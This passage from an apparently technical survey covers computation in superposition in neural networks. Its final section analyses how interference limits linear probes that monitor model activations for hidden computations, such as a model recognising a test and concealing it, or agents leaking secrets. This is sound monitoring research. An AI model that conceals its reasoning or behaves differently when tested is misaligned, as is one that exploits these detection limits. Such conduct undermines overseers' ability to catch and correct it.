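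Short training also lowers accuracy. The accuracy gap between one image and two narrowed as Menet and colleagues trained for longer, up to 1,200 passes through the data. At four images, the remaining suspected cause of lower accuracy is the conflict between separation and nonlinearity. The learned slopes moved closer to 1 as the number of images grew, which made the network more linear. Menet and colleagues say it is unclear whether accuracy falls because of interference or because the network adjusts to reduce it.

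### Why attention is harder to share

In *DataMUX*, Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) superposed 40 inputs in a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, and increased its throughput 18-fold. The system applies a different fixed linear transformation to each input, combines the results into one input of normal size, and runs the transformer on it. A trained layer then separates the outputs. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by less than 2 points with 20 inputs and less than 4 with 40. Training time rose almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

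These numbers are far higher than MIMOConv's, but Menet and colleagues argue that the tests did not require attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to move information between positions in a text. Attention gives each pair of positions one score, the exponential of the inner product between a "query" vector and a "key" vector. When these vectors are sums over several inputs, their inner product is roughly the sum of the inputs' own inner products. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so all the inputs share one score that mixes their individual scores.

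Suppose position 3 scores 8 and position 5 scores 1 in one text, and the scores are reversed in a second text. The product of the two texts' scores is 8 at both positions, so half of this attention goes to the wrong position for each text. A wider vector would not prevent this blurring, which occurs even with zero interference.

Menet and colleagues tested this on associative recall, where the network is given a list of paired characters and must return the partner of one of them. DataMUX scored 99% with one input but 20% with two. Their own transformer, MIMOFormer, scored 96.5% with two. It uses an approximate form of attention that keeps each input's attention scores attached to that input's vectors.

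MIMOFormer arranges k² inputs in a k × k grid. All of them share the layer, but each vector in the attention step is a sum over only k of them. The next table gives its average accuracy on five long-sequence tasks, where guessing would score about 34%. The baseline is the Performer, a transformer with the same approximate attention.

| What the network superposes | k | Deep model | Wide one-layer model |
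|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Performer) | 1 | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| Attention | 2 | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 2 | 56.0% | 57.1% |
| Attention | 4 | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| Attention, with k = 2 early in training | 4 | 54.8% | 57.5% |
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 4 | 45.0% | 47.8% |

The most accurate versions save little computation. In the deep model for the text task, superposing only the attention step removes 7% of the arithmetic at k = 2 and 11% at k = 4. Superposing the feed-forward layers as well removes 39% and 59%, but with both superposed at k = 4, the deep model does no better than guessing on a task about tracing paths in images.

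Training accounts for part of the decline. Starting with k = 2 for the first sixth of training and then switching to k = 4 raised the deep model's average by 5.5 points without changing the width or the final load. Doubling the training time improved MIMOFormer by 1.0 to 3.4 points and the Performer by less than half a point.

Interference is also substantial. Each inner product between a summed query and a summed key has one wanted term and k² − 1 unwanted ones. If a perfect match scores 1, the noise in 64 dimensions, a typical width for an attention head in these models, is about √(3/64) = 0.22 at k = 2 and √(15/64) = 0.48 at k = 4. Both limits therefore seem to matter at k = 4.

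### Many models in one set of weights

In 2019, Brian Cheung and colleagues proposed using superposition to store many models in one set of weights. In a simple version, each of T models has a random key of d signs, one for each input of a layer. We multiply each model's weights by its key and add up the T weight matrices. To run one model, we multiply the input by that model's key. The signs cancel for that model and scramble the contributions of the others.

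The interference follows the usual rule. If a neuron's weight vector has a cosine of c with its input, its signal-to-noise ratio is about

c √(d/(T − 1))

when the models' weights have similar sizes. With 1,000 inputs and 11 models, this is 5 for a neuron with a cosine of 0.5, but only 0.3 for one with a cosine of 0.03. Neurons that closely match their inputs survive, while those with weak matches do not.

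All T stored models interfere even when only one is running, so the load is T. The parameter limit also applies, because T arbitrary models contain T times as many bits as the single matrix that stores them. The scheme can therefore work only if the models tolerate errors or share some structure.

### Later work on superposed inputs

Training a whole network to process mixtures takes a lot of compute. *MUX-PLMs* (Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) does this training during a language model's general pre-training, though Menet and colleagues note that the design leaves the blurred attention in place. *RevMUX* (2024) instead adds multiplexing, the combining of several inputs into one, to a trained model without changing that model's weights.

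*Semantic Multiplexing* (Abdi, Meneghello and Restuccia, 2025) extended the approach of MIMONets to a radio link. The transmitter binds several images to keys, adds them and runs the first part of a network. The receiver runs the rest of the network and unbinds the answers. Training includes a model of the radio channel, so the network also learns to compensate for distortion. Going from two tasks to eight over a link with four antennas at each end lowered image-classification accuracy by less than 4%. Compared with earlier systems of this kind, the design cut latency by a factor of up to 8 and energy use by up to 25.

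Nonlinear mixing does not occur if the shared operation is linear. *Infrastructure-Native Computing with Electric Power Grids* (2026) simulates a small power grid that processes two images at once, encoded at different nodes. The grid's response to both is the sum of its responses to each, so the two signals only have to be separated at the output. However, a node's influence on the output depends on its location, so the nodes are not interchangeable.

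*MUX* (2026) superposes steps of reasoning instead of separate inputs. It combines several words of a language model's reasoning into one vector, with a different weight for each position. The words and their order are recoverable if no two sets of weights have the same sum, as with weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 don't meet this condition, because "A B B" and "B A A" both give A and B 0.5 each. Meeting the condition ensures that the vector stores the words unambiguously, but not that a later layer can read them through noise. *MUX* also proves that one such vector can represent all the open branches of a search, so a model can explore them in parallel.

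### Factoring a vector with a resonator network

If a vector is the product of several unknown codes, one from each of several codebooks, there is no known key to unbind it with. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, since four codebooks of 100 codes each give 100 million combinations. *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (2020) introduced a network that searches these combinations in superposition.

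Suppose c = x∘y∘z, where all the codes have entries of ±1 and ∘ is the elementwise product. Each codebook has m codes.

1. Start with an estimate of each factor that includes every candidate equally, by adding all the codes in its codebook and keeping only the signs.
2. Multiply c by the current estimates of y and z. If both were correct, the result would be exactly x.
3. Take the inner product of the result with each code in the first codebook. Add up the codes, weighted by these inner products, and keep the signs. This is the new estimate of x.
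4. Update y and z in the same way, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. Then replace each estimate with the nearest code.

The product of the three estimates is approximately a weighted sum of all m³ combinations, but the network handles only 3m codes. The weights shift towards the right combination as the estimates improve.

In the first step of the search, the signal is weaker than the noise. With d = 1,500 and m = 40, there are 64,000 combinations, and each initial estimate has a similarity of about √(2/(πm)), or 0.13, to the right code. Multiplying by two such estimates leaves a signal equal to the square of that similarity, about 0.016, compared with noise of 1/√d, or 0.026. *Cellular Automata Can Reduce Memory Requirements of Collective-State Computing* (2020) describes how cross-talk dominates the network at first and its state changes almost at random, until it suddenly converges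 on the solution.

Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019) found in *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization* that resonator networks eventually solved every problem of this size, while the standard optimisation methods they tested failed on about 30%. Those methods always settle on an answer, but often a wrong one. A resonator network is not guaranteed to settle, and every change the team made to guarantee it also made the network worse at factoring.

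### Operational capacity

Kent and colleagues defined operational capacity as the largest number of combinations at which the network gets at least 99% of the factors right, using at most one iteration per thousand combinations. In simulations, this capacity was about a hundred times that of the six alternatives, and it grew roughly as the square of the number of dimensions for every number of factors from two to seven. Their fitted curve for three factors gives about 34 million combinations at 5,000 dimensions and 166 million at 10,000.

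The 166 million combinations come from three codebooks of about 550 codes each, so each estimate bundles at most about 550 codes. For three factors, this maximum grows only as d^(2/3), which is consistent with the theory of bundling.

The theory does not predict the quadratic growth, and Kent and colleagues tried to derive it but could not. With F factors, the signal in the first iteration is about (2/(πm))^((F−1)/2), and the noise is 1/√d. If success required a fixed ratio between them, the number of combinations could grow only as d^(F/(F−1)), which is d² for two factors but d^1.5 for three and about d^1.2 for seven. At the measured capacity for three factors and 10,000 dimensions, the initial signal is only about a ninth of the noise, so the repeated updates extract much more than the first iteration alone would suggest.

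Capacity is limited by the difficulty of finding the right answer from a start dominated by interference. Training cannot be the limit, because the network has none. Instability of the right answer does not explain the limit either. In a version of the network that corrects for overlaps between codes, the right answer always reproduces itself exactly, yet capacity is nearly the same when d is large. Well below capacity, the network can often recover the factors even after 30% of the vector's entries have flipped.

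As the problem grows beyond capacity, more runs at first fail to converge, but those that do converge are still almost always correct, so the user can tell when the search has failed. With far larger codebooks, the network converges again, but on wrong answers. The codes in each codebook then span nearly the whole space, so their weighted sums can reproduce almost any vector, and the network stops at whatever state it is in.

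## Whether ordinary training produces computation in superposition

The designers of MIMONets and resonator networks put the data into superposition themselves, which nobody does in ordinary training. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's errors, and it can settle on weights that compute in some other way. Shi and colleagues point out that training isn't guaranteed to find any of the theoretical constructions. Most of the evidence on what training finds comes from networks small enough to inspect weight by weight.

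### A trained circuit for absolute values

The first example of computation in superposition came from Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 inputs. An absolute value normally takes two ReLUs, one for positive inputs and one for negative ones, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 inputs unless inputs share neurons. Each neuron was used for a single input when the inputs were dense, but for several when they were sparse enough.

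In one of the sharing patterns the team worked out, a neuron reads input A with weight 2 and input B with weight −½, and it feeds A's output with weight ½ and B's output with weight 2. If only A is on, with value 1, the neuron's activation is 2. A's output correctly receives 1, but B's output receives 4. If only B is on, with value −1, B's output correctly receives 1 and A's output receives just ¼. A therefore interferes with B's output much more than B interferes with A's. Another neuron corrects the larger error by pushing B's output below zero, and a final ReLU then sets it to zero.

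This is unlike the later theoretical constructions, which spread each computation over many randomly chosen neurons and average the results. Elhage and colleagues could not use the loss to measure how much the sharing helped, because making the inputs sparser changes the task.

### The compressed-computation dispute

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Each input was usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Braun and colleagues wanted a test case for methods that split a network's weights into meaningful parts.

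The obvious strategy is to give 50 of the 100 inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored input causes an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all the inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network beat this naive baseline on sparse inputs, which Braun and colleagues took as evidence that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to an accident of the design. The original network placed the 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carried this vector past the neurons and added it to their output. The target for each input x was x + ReLU(x), and the residual connection was supposed to supply the x. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so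 it supplied each input plus a little of all the others. To reach the target, the neurons had to cancel this cross-talk as well as compute the ReLUs. Their task was really

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a 100 × 100 matrix that mixes the inputs.

Bhagat and colleagues trained networks directly on this target and varied M. Without mixing, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing fell back to the baseline as soon as training continued on clean targets, so mixing did more than help training find a good solution. With random mixing matrices, the gain grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03. The neurons also mostly read and wrote along the 50 strongest directions in M. Weights built by hand from M alone also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained network did.

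Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single runs without error bars, and that the full mechanism remains unexplained. The central result is still convincing, and a short calculation explains it. Suppose one input is active, with value 1. The final layer is linear and reads only 50 neurons, so the table of outputs for all 100 possible inputs has rank at most 50. The correct table has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is 100. The closest table of rank 50 has a total squared error of 50, or ½ per input. The naive solution already achieves this, with an error of 0 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half, so no way of sharing neurons can do better under squared error when only one input is active.

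### Changing the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and the mixing with it, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. On average, two of the 100 inputs were active. Training on squared error again found the naive solution, but the network trained on the fourth power computed all 100 functions about equally well.

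The next table shows why the loss matters, again for one active input with value 1. It assumes that a network with shared neurons leaks equally into the other 99 outputs, at the rank–trace floor for 100 features in 50 dimensions, which is about 0.1 per unit of correct output.

| Solution | Correct output | Leak into each other output | Sum of squared errors | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
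| Naive, average over all inputs | 1 for half the inputs, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared, full strength | 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| Shared, half strength | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Shared, 82% strength | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.006 |

Sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. This doesn't lower the squared error, but it does lower a fourth-power loss, in which small errors count for almost nothing. Weakening every output slightly also reduces the leaks. The best strength in this calculation is 82%, and the trained network's outputs averaged 81%. Some of that agreement must be luck, since real leaks are uneven, but it supports the explanation. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues shared neurons under squared error, probably because the ReLU on its output could remove small leaks.

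Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and all of them led to sharing, so the effect is not specific to the fourth power. To measure how evenly a network's errors are spread across its inputs, they divided the standard deviation of the 100 errors by their mean. This ratio is 0 if all the errors are the same, and 1 if half are zero and the other half are equal. It was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the higher exponents, with almost no variation between runs.

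They then worked out how the network does it. Each input has large positive weights, averaging 0.34, to between five and seven neurons, and slightly negative weights to all the others. These neurons are the input's codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The ReLU removes the small negative signals, and the output layer reads each result from roughly the same neurons that encode it.

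Several interventions support this account. When the team moved the activations that one input produced onto the neurons of another input's codeword, the largest output switched to the second input's in every pair they tested. They also replaced all the weights with values set by three adjustable numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output layer. This raised the loss by 13%, whereas the naive solution's loss is 28 times the trained network's. The choice of neurons hardly mattered, as long as the codewords overlapped little. Artificial codes with evenly shared neurons and few overlaps had a loss 12% above the trained network's, compared with 90% for purely random codes.

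The solution resembles the sparse random codes of Hänni and colleagues, though their theory covers yes-or-no features. This network computes continuous functions in one layer, without error correction. Borobia and colleagues class the network's output layer as a linear readout, and they see the whole dispute as being about which decoding interface a trained network maintains.

In the main experiment, each input had its own dimension, so only the computation was compressed. In a variant where the 100 inputs shared 50 dimensions, the errors were less even, with a ratio of 0.20. A network with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons had a ratio of 0.06, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether this network used the same kind of code.

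### Learned logic gates

In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas tested whether training finds the universal-AND layer of Hänni and colleagues. He trained networks with 100 inputs and a linear readout for every pair of inputs, usually with 1,000 hidden neurons and three inputs on at a time. In the theoretical design, each neuron connects to a small random subset of the inputs. In the trained networks, every neuron connected to every input with one of two weights, typically 0.1 for about three-quarters of the connections and −0.25 for the rest.

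For any pair of inputs, these weights divide the neurons into four groups. The table gives the activation of a neuron in each group when the bias is 0.05 and all other inputs are off.

| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
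| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout adds the first and last groups, subtracts the two in the middle and multiplies the result by four.

This is essentially the readout that recovers ANDs from a layer of random weights. Newgas confirmed the connection by freezing the first layer at random values and finding that the network learned a similar readout. The two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Training therefore came close to the known construction with a random layer rather than the carefully designed one, and the network mostly had to learn the readout.

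Newgas estimates that the dense circuit is less noisy than the sparse design when few inputs are active, because each AND averages over more neurons. His argument is approximate and concerns large networks. At the size he trained, the sparse design's formula connects each neuron to about two-thirds of the inputs, so it would not be sparse either. Training also penalised large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons. Even networks with enough neurons to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own neuron did not do so. With ten or more active inputs, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as outputting 0.4 for each active member of a pair.

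Adler and colleagues looked in trained networks for the output channels used in Adler and Shavit's construction, where both inputs of an AND connect to the same set of neurons. One network had 16 hidden neurons and 16 inputs grouped into eight pairs. It had to output 1 if both inputs in any pair were on. The two inputs in each pair had nearly identical weights to the neurons that raise the output. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights to the same six neurons. These neurons had negative biases, so a single active input had little effect.

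The channels overlap, and one neuron belongs to four of them. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs but share two neurons, so they produce a weak false signal when both are on. The network counters this with neurons that lower the output. One of them has positive weights for inputs 3 and 4, so it responds strongly to this false pair. Its weights for inputs 3 and 11, a true pair, have opposite signs, so their contributions largely cancel. The channels match the theoretical construction, but the neurons that lower the output for false pairs are not part of it.

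Adler and colleagues could infer the task's input pairs from the structure of the weights. For each input, they looked for the other input with the most similar weights, ignoring signs. This recovered the pairs almost perfectly whenever the network had seen enough examples to learn the task well.

A network with 16 neurons can compute eight ANDs without sharing neurons between them. Adler and colleagues suggest that training settles on shared neurons anyway because there are far more overlapping arrangements than separate ones. In their larger test, networks with 16, 32 or 64 neurons had to recognise up to 64 combinations of four inputs. Sharing did not clearly increase capacity there, since training errors began to build up once there were about as many combinations as neurons.

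### Memorised names and learned Bloom filters

Cancellation appeared again in a 2026 experiment on memorising names. The network's task was to identify whether a first and last name belonged to one of eight famous athletes.

The two researchers first designed a solution by hand. Each of six neurons covers four athletes and fires if the first name and surname both come from its group. A correct pair such as "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, while a false pair such as "Peyton Ruth" activates at most two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. The number of neurons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of athletes, and 12 neurons are enough for 64 athletes.

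A trained network with six neurons used this method only in part. Some of its neurons worked in twos, using subtraction to check whether names matched. If "Babe" has the weight 1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" has 2 and "Manning" −2, the weights of a correct pair of names sum to 0. An incorrect pair leaves a remainder, and one neuron detects positive remainders while the other detects negative ones. Two neurons can store any number of name pairs this way, provided that no name appears in more than one pair.

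The subtraction method stores more facts than it uses neurons, but it does not use superposition. It depends on a precise weight for each name, so it is compatible with Adler and Shavit's limit, which is measured in bits, not neurons. Its output also shows only whether the pair is valid, not which athlete it names, and later layers might need the athlete's identity.

Gibson, who designed the ping-pong construction, found a closer match to theory in *neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026). His network receives a sum of several token vectors, each with a random strength, and must give those tokens equal probability and all other tokens almost none. There are many more tokens than dimensions, so the inputs are in superposition too.

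Training gave each token a pattern of large and small weights that works like a Bloom filter code. The hidden layer combines the patterns of the active tokens and brings every position they cover to about the same level, regardless of how strong the tokens are. The output then measures how much of each token's pattern is covered. The large input weights and large output weights were in exactly the same positions.

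The errors also fit Gibson's explanation. When the active tokens together covered an absent token's whole pattern, the network divided the probability almost equally among the true tokens and the false one. Absent tokens with one uncovered position received much less. The explanation is incomplete, however, because it does not account for how nearly equal the probabilities are.

The loss here compares probabilities, as it does when a language model learns to predict the next token, so computation in superposition does not require a fourth-power loss. But Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters to produce their outputs. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) reports that some attention heads in transformers seem to test whether a token has appeared before. A Bloom filter performs this kind of test, but a head could perform it without computing in superposition.

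### Evidence from language models

All of these small networks have one hidden layer and features that the researchers chose. A language model has many layers, and its features are unknown, so the evidence that it computes in superposition is indirect.

Polysemantic neurons are common in such models, but they are weak evidence of computation in superposition. Besides rotated feature directions, Shi and colleagues list two other possible explanations for them, which are redundancy caused by noise in training and sharing that arises even when a network has more neurons than it needs, as in the network with eight ANDs. Some of the apparent meanings may also be illusory. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the inputs that most activate a random direction show a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activate a trained neuron. Neurons may also mix features because mixing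 helps with classification. Brain cells that respond to combinations of task variables make those combinations easier to classify, which can be useful even when there are plenty of cells. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) looks at the connections between features. If two layers store their features in superposition, multiplying out the weights between them gives a connection from every feature in one layer to every feature in the next. Many of these connections serve no purpose and are side effects of overlapping feature directions. The paper calls them interference weights.

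One of Olah and colleagues' toy networks passes 100 features through 20 dimensions and should return each feature unchanged. Only 100 of its 10,000 connections are useful, and the other 9,900 are interference weights. If the network represents every feature at full strength, the rank–trace floor requires the interference weights to have a typical size of at least 0.2. When Olah and colleagues trained two such networks from different random starts, the useful connections were large and positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

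Anthropic researchers saw a similar pattern in 2023 when they compared the connections from features to output tokens in two one-layer language models. For some features, useful and useless connections overlapped in size, so deleting the small ones would not remove only the useless ones. A better test is to remove each connection and see whether the loss rises, but ten million features would have 100 trillion connections to test.

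The resemblance suggests that real models contain interference weights. But the connections in the one-layer models are linear, so they are evidence that features are stored in superposition, not that functions are computed in superposition. Olah and colleagues present their results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

The error-correction experiments of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, described earlier, test computation more directly. The exponent p they measure is above 2 if a model singles out the tested directions. In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 2.62) for pairs of directions such as male–female. It averaged 2.05 in the most demanding control, which used differences between the activations for randomly paired prompts. These directions have the same statistical origin but no shared meaning.

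The true effect could be larger, because the directions in the language models are estimates, and errors in them may have lowered p. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions whose cosine similarity with the true ones was about 0.8.

This is the strongest evidence so far that language models compute in superposition, but it confirms only one consequence of the theory. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that a model could have learned to be robust to small disturbances in general. Its normal activations might also lie near a curved surface, and later layers might pull disturbed activations back towards it. This would not require fixed feature directions. In preliminary searches for directions with the highest p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

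## What interference implies for detecting a hidden computation

A hidden computation is one that a network performs without leaving any trace in its output text. For example, a model might infer that a prompt is a test and write an answer that gives no sign of this. To detect such a computation, a monitor has to read the activations, where the relevant feature overlaps with many others. This overlap causes interference, which limits what the monitor can detect as well as what the network can compute.

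### The signal and the noise

Suppose that the hidden computation activates a feature with strength a, and that the monitor is a linear probe aimed exactly along the feature's direction. If k other features are active at strength 1, the reading is a plus interference of about √(k/d). The feature therefore stands

a / √(k/d) = a√(d/k)

standard deviations above the interference. The noise term is the one that Li and colleagues give for a single probe, but the detection figures below are new calculations, not results from the papers. They assume random feature directions and a random set of active features on each input.

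With d = 4,096 and k = 25, the noise has a standard deviation of 5/64, or about 0.08. A feature of strength 1 is therefore 12.8 standard deviations above the noise, a feature of strength 0.5 is 6.4 above, and a feature of strength 0.1 is only 1.3 above.

### One input in a million

The monitor raises an alarm when the reading exceeds a threshold. If the hidden computation occurs on one input in a million, almost every input could trigger a false alarm. Limiting false alarms to one per million inputs requires a threshold of about 4.75 standard deviations, or a reading of 0.37 in this layer. Even then, about half of the alarms are false, because each million inputs produce about one real alarm and one false one.

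Let π be the base rate, s the share of real cases that raise an alarm and q the share of ordinary inputs that do. Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are real = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same rule to the surveillance of people. The next table uses a base rate of one in a million. Its last column shows how strong a feature must be for the probe to detect it 99% of the time.

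| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 0.07% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 32 | 3% | 0.49 |
| 4.75 | 1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 5.2 | 0.1 | 91% | 0.59 |
| 5.6 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.62 |

Making a feature 1.5 times as strong is enough to turn a monitor's alarms from almost all false to almost all real, because extreme values of a normal variable are so rare. Monitors in practice cannot rely on this, for several reasons.

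The number of active features, k, varies between inputs. Suppose 99% of inputs have 25 active features and 1% have 100. The noise is twice as large on the inputs with 100, and those inputs alone produce about 87 false alarms per million at a threshold of 0.37. The monitor can correct for this by dividing each reading by the length of the activation vector, which grows as √k.

Assuming k = 25 is also optimistic, since the published dictionaries described earlier use between 10 and about 200 active features. With 100 active features, a probe with a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations detects a feature 99% of the time only if the feature's strength is at least 1.1. With 200, the threshold is 1.05, so the probe would miss a feature of strength 1 more than half the time.

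A language model also has an activation vector at every token. Limiting false alarms to one per million texts of 1,000 tokens each requires raising the threshold to about 6 standard deviations.

Interference is not the only cause of false alarms. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a probe on AI agents that held a secret while another agent pressed them to reveal it. The probe scored each call to the model before the model wrote anything. In further trials, it flagged 97% to 100% of the disclosures that came right after the agent had read the secret, whether or not the rules allowed them. A wider layer would not prevent the false alarms on allowed disclosures, because the probe was responding to something actually present rather than to interference.

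Raghav's main test also shows how much the base rate matters. About 2% of the calls leaked the secret. At a threshold exceeded by 5% of calls in harmless control episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks, and 24% of its alarms were real. If only one call in a million leaked the secret, and the probe's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 67,000 would be real. Stopping the agent at every alarm would also stop 59% of the episodes in which it never leaked.

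*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions, sets a lenient standard for a useful monitor. The monitor must miss at most 25% of cases, and at least 70% of its alarms must be real at a base rate of 8%. None of the models met both conditions. A monitor that catches 75% of cases meets this standard if its false-alarm rate is at most 2.8%. At a base rate of one in a million, its false-alarm rate could be only about 3 in 10 million for 70% of its alarms to be real.

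One practical response is to use two stages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system in which a probe that takes little compute settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model that takes more. In the layer described above, a probe with a threshold of 3 standard deviations would pass on about 1,350 ordinary inputs per million. For half of the final alarms to be real, the second stage could wrongly confirm only about one of those 1,350. The second stage needs information that the first lacks. When Raghav required a text check on the same input to agree with the probe, the best combination caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10 at the same limit on false alarms.

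### Why faint features are hard for the network too

A hidden feature has to affect something later in the network to contribute to the computation. The next layer reads the same activation vector as the monitor, with the same interference. A probe with the same weights and threshold as a unit in that layer would give the same output on every input, so it would make the same errors. A feature too weak for the best such probe to detect reliably is therefore also too weak for any single threshold unit in that layer to use reliably.

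A feature of strength 0.2 stands 2.6 standard deviations above the noise. A unit with its threshold at half that height would miss the feature 10% of the time and fire falsely on 10% of ordinary inputs. If the feature was meant to start a computation on one input in a million, the unit would also start it by mistake on 100,000 of the others in each million. Raising the threshold to 4.75 standard deviations would prevent almost all of these mistakes, but the unit would then miss the feature 99% of the time. The base-rate problem that makes a rare computation hard to monitor therefore also makes it hard to trigger reliably.

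This makes hiding a computation harder but not impossible. False starts may do little harm in the network, whereas people have to investigate false alarms. The argument also assumes that the monitor has the right direction and that the network relies on one unit reading one vector.

### Known and unknown directions

Training builds a feature's direction into the weights that write and read it, but the people who build the monitor have to find it. If the probe's direction has a cosine of c with the true one, the signal falls to

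c a√(d/k)

standard deviations. At full strength, the signal reaches the 4.75 threshold only if c is at least 0.37.

One option is to test many candidate directions. If there are a million candidates and we allow at most one false alarm per million inputs across all of them, each reading can exceed the threshold by chance only once in 10¹² times. This raises the threshold from 4.75 to 7.0 standard deviations, or from 0.37 to 0.55. The increase is modest because the largest of n noisy readings grows only as √(2 ln n).

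A longer list of directions does not help if the right one is missing. The closest of a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.08 with the true one, so a full-strength feature would stand about one standard deviation above the noise. Searching all directions on a single input does not work either, because the activation vector always has a large inner product with its own direction, about 5 here. Even with a complete list, someone would have to know which directions indicate trouble, because about 25 of them are active on every ordinary input.

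The monitor's builders can also estimate the direction from verified examples of the hidden computation. The simplest method is to average the activations over n examples and subtract the average for ordinary inputs. The interference in one example has a length of about √k, and averaging reduces this to √(k/n). The estimate's cosine with the true direction is then

c = a / √(a² + k/n)

if ordinary inputs are plentiful. The table gives the resulting signal for the same layer.

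| Verified examples | Cosine at strength 1 | Signal at strength 1 | Signal at strength ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 12.6 | 6.1 |
| Direction known exactly | 1 | 12.8 | 6.4 |

Ten examples are enough to detect a strong feature, but detecting one half as strong takes more than a hundred. These figures apply when the examples have nothing else in common. If all the examples come from conversations about finance, their average also contains the finance features, and the probe will respond to those too.

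In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised the chance of ranking a positive above a negative by about 5 percentage points on both tasks. With 50 to 150 positives, this advantage almost disappeared.

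They also had a language model write extra positives. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse.

These results suggest that a monitor's builders can learn a useful direction from a few cases. However, spam is an easy concept for a language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim's strictest measure allowed false alarms on 1% of negatives, or 10,000 per million. The method also needs at least one verified case, which may not exist if no one has ever discovered the hidden computation.

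### Combining evidence

A network can combine several readings. Adding up n readings with independent noise raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n. How much this helps in practice depends on whether the noise is independent.

When several neurons read an activation vector along the same direction, they all receive the same interference, so averaging them doesn't reduce it. Averaging can help when the neurons mix different features. In the AND layer of Hänni and colleagues, for example, only an average over many neurons shows which two inputs are on. A monitor that reads one neuron at a time would miss this, but a linear probe on the whole layer can compute that average.

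Evidence from different layers is only partly independent, because all layers add to the same residual stream and much of the interference in one layer persists in the next.

Combining readings from many positions in a text offers a larger gain. Suppose that a feature of strength 0.1 is active at 100 of the 1,000 tokens in a text. At each of those tokens it is 1.3 standard deviations above the noise, too little for an alarm that checks each token separately. Attention could add up the readings from those 100 tokens, which would raise the signal to 12.8 standard deviations if the noise were independent across tokens. A monitor that averaged over the whole text would reach only 4.0, because the other 900 tokens add noise but no signal. To match the network, the monitor would have to find the tokens where the feature is active. In practice both would gain less, because neighbouring tokens share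 a topic and therefore many active features, which makes their noise correlated.

A vision model may use weak evidence in this way. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a transformer to count objects in simple images. They copied one object's activations from a two-object image to the same object in a one-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, even though linear probes read the total count poorly from such activations. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was collecting weak traces of the count, but call this interpretation preliminary.

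The probes may also have understated how much information could be read from the activations. Each probe had to distinguish ten possible counts, and the data set contained only 750 training images for activations with 768 dimensions.

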